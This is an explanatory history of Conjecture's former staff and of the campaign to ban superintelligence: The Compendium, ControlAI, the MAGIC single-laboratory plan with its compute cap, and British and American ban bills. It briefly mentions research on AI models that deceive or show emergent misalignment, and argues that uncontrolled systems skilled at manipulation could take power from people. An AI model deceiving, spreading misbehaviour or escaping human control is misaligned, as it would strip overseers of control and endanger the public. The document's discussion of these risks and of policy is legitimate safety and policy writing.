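Two people wrote *Simulators* under the name janus, and both left in late 2022. Many of the interpretability researchers followed in the first half of 2023, after the move to Cognitive Emulation. Sharkey and Millidge had both left by mid-June.

One commenter wrote that Leahy had told the interpretability team to work on Cognitive Emulation instead, and that most of them then left. The commenter also said that Conjecture had abruptly cancelled an interpretability workshop after some participants had flown to Britain for it, and that they had heard at least half a dozen accounts of working or applying there, none of them positive. A current employee replied that all six colleagues they had asked enjoyed the job, and a former employee also recommended the company. People who stayed are likely to be happier than those who left, so the six colleagues' answers are little evidence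 of why others left. The commenter gave the order of events but not the researchers' own reasons for leaving.

Millidge helped found Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour such as deception. Sharkey and Braun went there too. Millidge later moved to California and co-founded Zyphra, an AI company that had about 50 people by early 2026.

Black joined the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. AISI's *Sid Black*, his staff page, lists him as a research engineer. MATS's *Sid Black*, a profile by a training programme for safety researchers, describes his work at the institute as building tests of what AI agents can do on their own. He has also worked in the institute's Model Transparency team, where he, Satvik Golechha and Joseph Bloom released code and trained models for research on emergent misalignment,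 in which a model that learns one kind of bad behaviour begins to misbehave more widely.

### How the predictions turned out

Omega expected Conjecture's early research to have limited impact. They were wrong about sparse autoencoders, which they listed among the company's work but did not assess. Marius had told them that this research was already changing what some independent researchers worked on, and other teams were using the method successfully before the end of 2023. Omega's low estimate for polytopes and *Simulators* was close to Conjecture's own published estimate.

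The critics also doubted that Cognitive Emulation could succeed, and they were more accurate on this point. By 2025 Conjecture was presenting it mainly as a way to build reliable business software, a much smaller aim than making the arrival of AGI safe. A year later the company was closing.

The critics thought Conjecture might fail to make its products profitable and then turn to building ever larger language models. The company did not last as a business, but its published plans moved towards small models trained for particular tasks.

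## The campaign to stop AGI: The Compendium and ControlAI

Cognitive Emulation was slower than the usual way of building AI, so it could make the arrival of AGI safer only if other developers slowed down too. Leahy wanted governments to make them slow down, and from 2023 he asked governments to do more and more.

### From a pause to a single laboratory

In March 2023 Leahy signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In May he signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also signed the statement, which was easy to sign because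 it did not commit them to any action.

Leahy was more specific at the House of Lords. He wanted liability for developers whose systems cause harm, a compute cap (a legal limit on the computation used to train an AI model), and a tested ability to shut dangerous systems down. Liability gives a company a financial reason to be careful, but it is useless against a disaster that leaves nobody to sue. A cap is meant to prevent the most dangerous systems from being built.

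Liability also requires someone to blame. *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) gives the example of a Facebook engineer who adds a line of code that makes posts by an ethnic minority less visible. A court could find the line and the person who wrote it. If a neural network learns to do the same from data, the company can blame the algorithm. The founders therefore saw making software understandable as a legal matter as well as a technical one.

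The British government invited Leahy to speak at the first AI Safety Summit, which it held in November 2023. He warned beforehand that the summit might achieve very little, and he accused the big AI companies of trying to escape government oversight. By then he was working with ControlAI, a nonprofit campaign group led by Andrea Miotti, to demand a pause in AGI development.

Miotti also worked at Conjecture, and in October 2023 he helped write *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), a plan for what should follow a pause. Some web pages credit the plan to other people, but *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, lists the same three names. None of the three founded Conjecture.

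Under the plan, one secure international laboratory would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Everywhere else, governments would ban training runs above a set size, and the authors suggested a limit of 10²⁴ operations. A common rule of thumb estimates the size of a run by multiplying the model's parameters by the number of word fragments in its training text, and then by six. For GPT-3 that gives

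6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3 × 10²³

so the limit would have allowed a run about three times as large. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵, or twenty times over the limit. The plan would therefore have barred companies from repeating what OpenAI had already done.

Cloud-computing companies would enforce the limit, since most AI developers rent their hardware and the cloud companies already track how much each customer uses. Member states would check on one another, keep a directory of advanced chips and refuse to export them to non-member countries. Hausenloy and colleagues cited an estimate by the researcher Lennart Heim that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, could assemble enough hardware to train a leading model.

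They accepted that better training methods would weaken the limit. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, then after five years a training run of 10²⁴ operations could achieve what had once taken 3 × 10²⁵, more than the estimate for GPT-4. They proposed lowering the limit over time to compensate. But each reduction would apply the limit to more organisations, and thousands are much harder to monitor than 30.

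The laboratory would look for designs that are safe from the start, and the authors named Cognitive Emulation as one candidate. They conceded that such designs could not compete with ordinary models that had more computing power, and that there was little evidence for them so far. Conjecture's own proposal had left open what would happen if Cognitive Emulation lost the race, but under this plan the race would have to be illegal.

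Hausenloy and colleagues also thought that many independent groups would probably make faster progress on safety than researchers gathered in one place, so they allowed for a network of fewer than ten laboratories. They did not discuss whether governments would agree to the plan. In *Taking control* (2023), Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed combining the laboratory with a global compute cap, which was meant to let its researchers work without being drawn into a race.

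### The argument of *The Compendium*

In late 2024 Leahy and Alfour set out their reasons in *The Compendium*, a long online text written with Miotti, Chris Scammell and Adam Shimi, who had run Conjecture's incubator. *The Compendium* argues that the race to AGI threatens humanity with extinction. Leahy and his co-authors said that most of the points were familiar but that nobody had put the whole view in one place, and they promised to revise the text as they changed their minds.

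The argument starts from the claim that developers grow AI systems instead of writing them. Leahy and Alfour's roadmap, published soon afterwards, illustrates this with a former Oracle employee's description of the company's database program. The program has millions of lines of code that nobody fully understands, so after changing one line an engineer has to run millions of tests, which takes days. Leahy and Alfour think AI is worse, because Oracle's engineers can at least test one part of the program separately. They go too far when they say that nobody can look inside a neural network, since Conjecture's own sparse autoencoders were a way to do so. But the argument depends only on the weaker claim that nobody can yet inspect a large model and list everything it can do, which is true.

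The next premise is that capability is outpacing control. In most engineering, people who don't understand what they are building soon get stuck. But an AI developer can get a more capable system by adding data and computing power, without understanding it any better.

People have often used things before they understood them, as early chemists did, but Leahy and Alfour argued that AI is different. Chemists who made mistakes breathed poisonous fumes or blew themselves up, which gave them a strong reason to learn, while the harm from AI is slower and falls on other people. As an example, they blamed social media's recommendation algorithms for addiction and loneliness, though they admitted that the exact cause was hard to identify. That admission weakens the example, because it leaves unclear how much of the harm the algorithms caused.

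The third premise is that the companies will not stop themselves. *The Compendium* divides the people driving the race into five groups. The "utopists" at the leading AI companies started it, because they want to build AGI first and use it to bring about the future they prefer. Big technology firms paid for their work and are gradually taking control of it. Accelerationists think that technical progress is good in itself, zealots want superintelligence to succeed humanity, and opportunists want to make money. Governments are now joining the race.

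This account of motives is difficult to test. A simpler explanation is that each company would like to slow down but fears that its rivals would not. Voluntary limits are less likely to work if the first explanation is right, because people who want to control AGI themselves have less reason to keep such an agreement. Either explanation is a reason for a law that binds everyone. As evidence that companies resist even mild rules, Leahy and Alfour cited SB 1047, a California bill that they said would have made developers liable when AI caused more than $500 million of damage. Technology companies fought it, and the governor vetoed it in September 2024.

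*The Compendium* concludes that superintelligence built under these conditions would lead to human extinction, so governments have to prevent it. It asks readers to talk about the danger in public, press their representatives to act and avoid contributing to AGI. Leahy made the same case to a wider audience in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI* (2024).

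### Where the argument is weakest

The step from losing control to extinction attracts the most disagreement. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that the wish to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence, so a machine would have it only if someone built it in. Leahy's argument does not depend on such a wish. He said before the 2023 summit that if people build systems better than themselves at business, politics and manipulation, and do not control them, the future will belong to those systems. His argument makes it plausible that people would lose power, but it does not show that they would all die.

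*The Compendium* also treats disaster as the expected result, which is a more certain view than most AI researchers hold. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that leading researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 or 20 percent, and sometimes far higher. The gap is somewhat smaller than it looks, because a researcher's 20 percent may include the chance that nobody builds superintelligence, or that someone learns to control it first, while Leahy and Alfour describe what happens if neither is true. A 10 percent chance of extinction would still justify very strict rules, so the case for government action does not depend on their level of confidence.

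Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, has written that slowing AI down "will cost lives", according to California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*. The campaign needs an answer to this, because if AI can cure diseases, a delay means that people die whom an earlier cure would have saved. ControlAI's campaign statement says that specialised AI for science and medicine should continue, and that only superintelligence has to stop. This is a good answer for a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, but it is less convincing for general-purpose models, which also help scientists and which a limit like the one in the 2023 plan would have severely restricted.

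Other readers disliked the tone. One objected on a forum that a claim in the prologue was false and would make people think the writers did not understand AI. Leahy and colleagues replied that the prologue was adversarial on purpose, unlike the rest of the text, and that they would wait to see whether it put people off. Another reader thought the introduction skipped the hardest step for a newcomer, which is understanding why an AGI might kill everyone. This reader said most people imagine that an AGI would be human-like and cooperative, so they need that explanation early.

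### ControlAI and its links to Conjecture

ControlAI took this argument to politicians. Some accounts call Leahy a co-founder, but ControlAI's *Andrea Miotti* describes Miotti as "the founder and CEO", and ControlAI's *Connor Leahy* credits Leahy with founding only EleutherAI and Conjecture. Leahy advised the group before he became its US director in 2026, and Alfour is also an adviser. In October 2023, when ControlAI was already campaigning, Miotti still listed Conjecture as his employer. The two organisations shared people and aims, but this does not show that Conjecture paid for the campaign.

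ControlAI's main plan is *A Narrow Path*, which Miotti and several co-authors published in October 2024. In the first phase, governments would prohibit superintelligence for 20 years. In the second, they would build international institutions strong enough to keep the ban in force when countries are in conflict. People would develop powerful AI only in the third phase, using a science of intelligence that does not exist yet. The ban would last far longer than the six-month pause proposed in 2023, but it would have a narrower target. Leahy campaigned against AGI in 2023, while ControlAI now concentrates on superintelligence and presents most other AI as useful.

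ControlAI does not support a moratorium on AI data centres, because that would not deal with the risk of extinction. Its focus on extinction risk makes it easier to approach politicians who like AI, but also makes the campaign depend on where the line between ordinary AI and superintelligence falls.

According to ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*, the group briefed more than 400 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany between November 2024 and August 2026, and also briefed the British prime minister's office. More than 100 British lawmakers had backed its campaign by December 2025 and more than 125 by August 2026, when it also had over 30 supporters in Canada. The British supporters include Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, and the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds.

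In the United States, ControlAI says it has briefed over 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025. That figure counts members and staff together, so it could include few elected members. The group also says it has helped people send more than 195,000 messages to their representatives. Leahy testified to the Canadian House of Commons committee on access to information, privacy and ethics during the parliament that opened in May 2025.

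These numbers measure effort and attention. A lawmaker can sign a general statement about superintelligence with little political risk, and may not vote for a law that would put companies out of business. Critics warned in 2023 that Conjecture's outreach was losing goodwill among policymakers, but more than 100 signatures suggest that any such damage was limited.

ControlAI's methods have also attracted criticism. In April 2026 the *Washington Post* examined the practice of paying online creators to warn about AI. ControlAI lists the article among its press coverage and says it briefs creators and helps them make educational videos. Advertising a political cause is legal and common, and AI companies hire lobbyists. But viewers trust a creator partly because they think the opinion is the creator's own, so they can judge a sponsored warning fairly only if they know who paid for it.

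### Bills in London and Washington

In a debate on 8 January 2026, a peer urged the British government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international ban (Parallel Parliament, 2026). ControlAI was meanwhile turning the same demands into a bill. Its *UK ASI Draft Bill* says the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg helped write it.

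Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the bill on 8 September. It would make developing superintelligence in Britain a crime, punishable by large fines or prison, and would require the government to seek a worldwide ban. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that the bill covers AI that could seriously damage national security because it can neutralise, displace or get round the authorities.

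That definition describes the danger more directly than a compute cap does, but it is much harder to apply. The operations in a training run can be counted before it starts, but nobody can reliably tell in advance whether the finished system will be able to outwit a government, and testing it afterwards may be too late. ControlAI's draft therefore also provides for monitoring and restricting the precursors of superintelligence. The law's effect on ordinary companies would depend largely on what counted as a precursor.

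Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and to use Britain's coming presidency of the G20 to pursue a treaty. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that the group included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. The government refused to support the bill. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that it was willing to consider narrower national security measures. Parliament scheduled the next debate on the bill for 13 November, but bills from individual members rarely become law without government help.

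In Washington, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a similar bill on 3 September. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, says the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) reported that they unveiled it on 23 September, with plans for a new Department of Artificial Intelligence. The same day, Miotti's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) urged governments not to wait for another warning shot. ControlAI had said it was working with legislators in several countries on such bans, but that does not establish that it was responsible for this one. Pinsent Masons thought the American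 bill unlikely to progress against a Republican majority that favours AI development.

In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen argued that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would forbid. If so, the sponsors must either ban products that millions of people use or narrow the bill's definition to systems nobody has built.

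Neither bill had become law by early December 2026, but the British government had moved some way towards the campaign's concerns. On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, and that people must always keep control of it. He based his warning on conversations with the leaders of AI companies and with the AI Security Institute, the government body that Black had joined after leaving Conjecture. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out Burnham's plan for an international agreement on AI safety at the G20. The plan covers human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers and protection against misuse, but does not include a ban on superintelligence.
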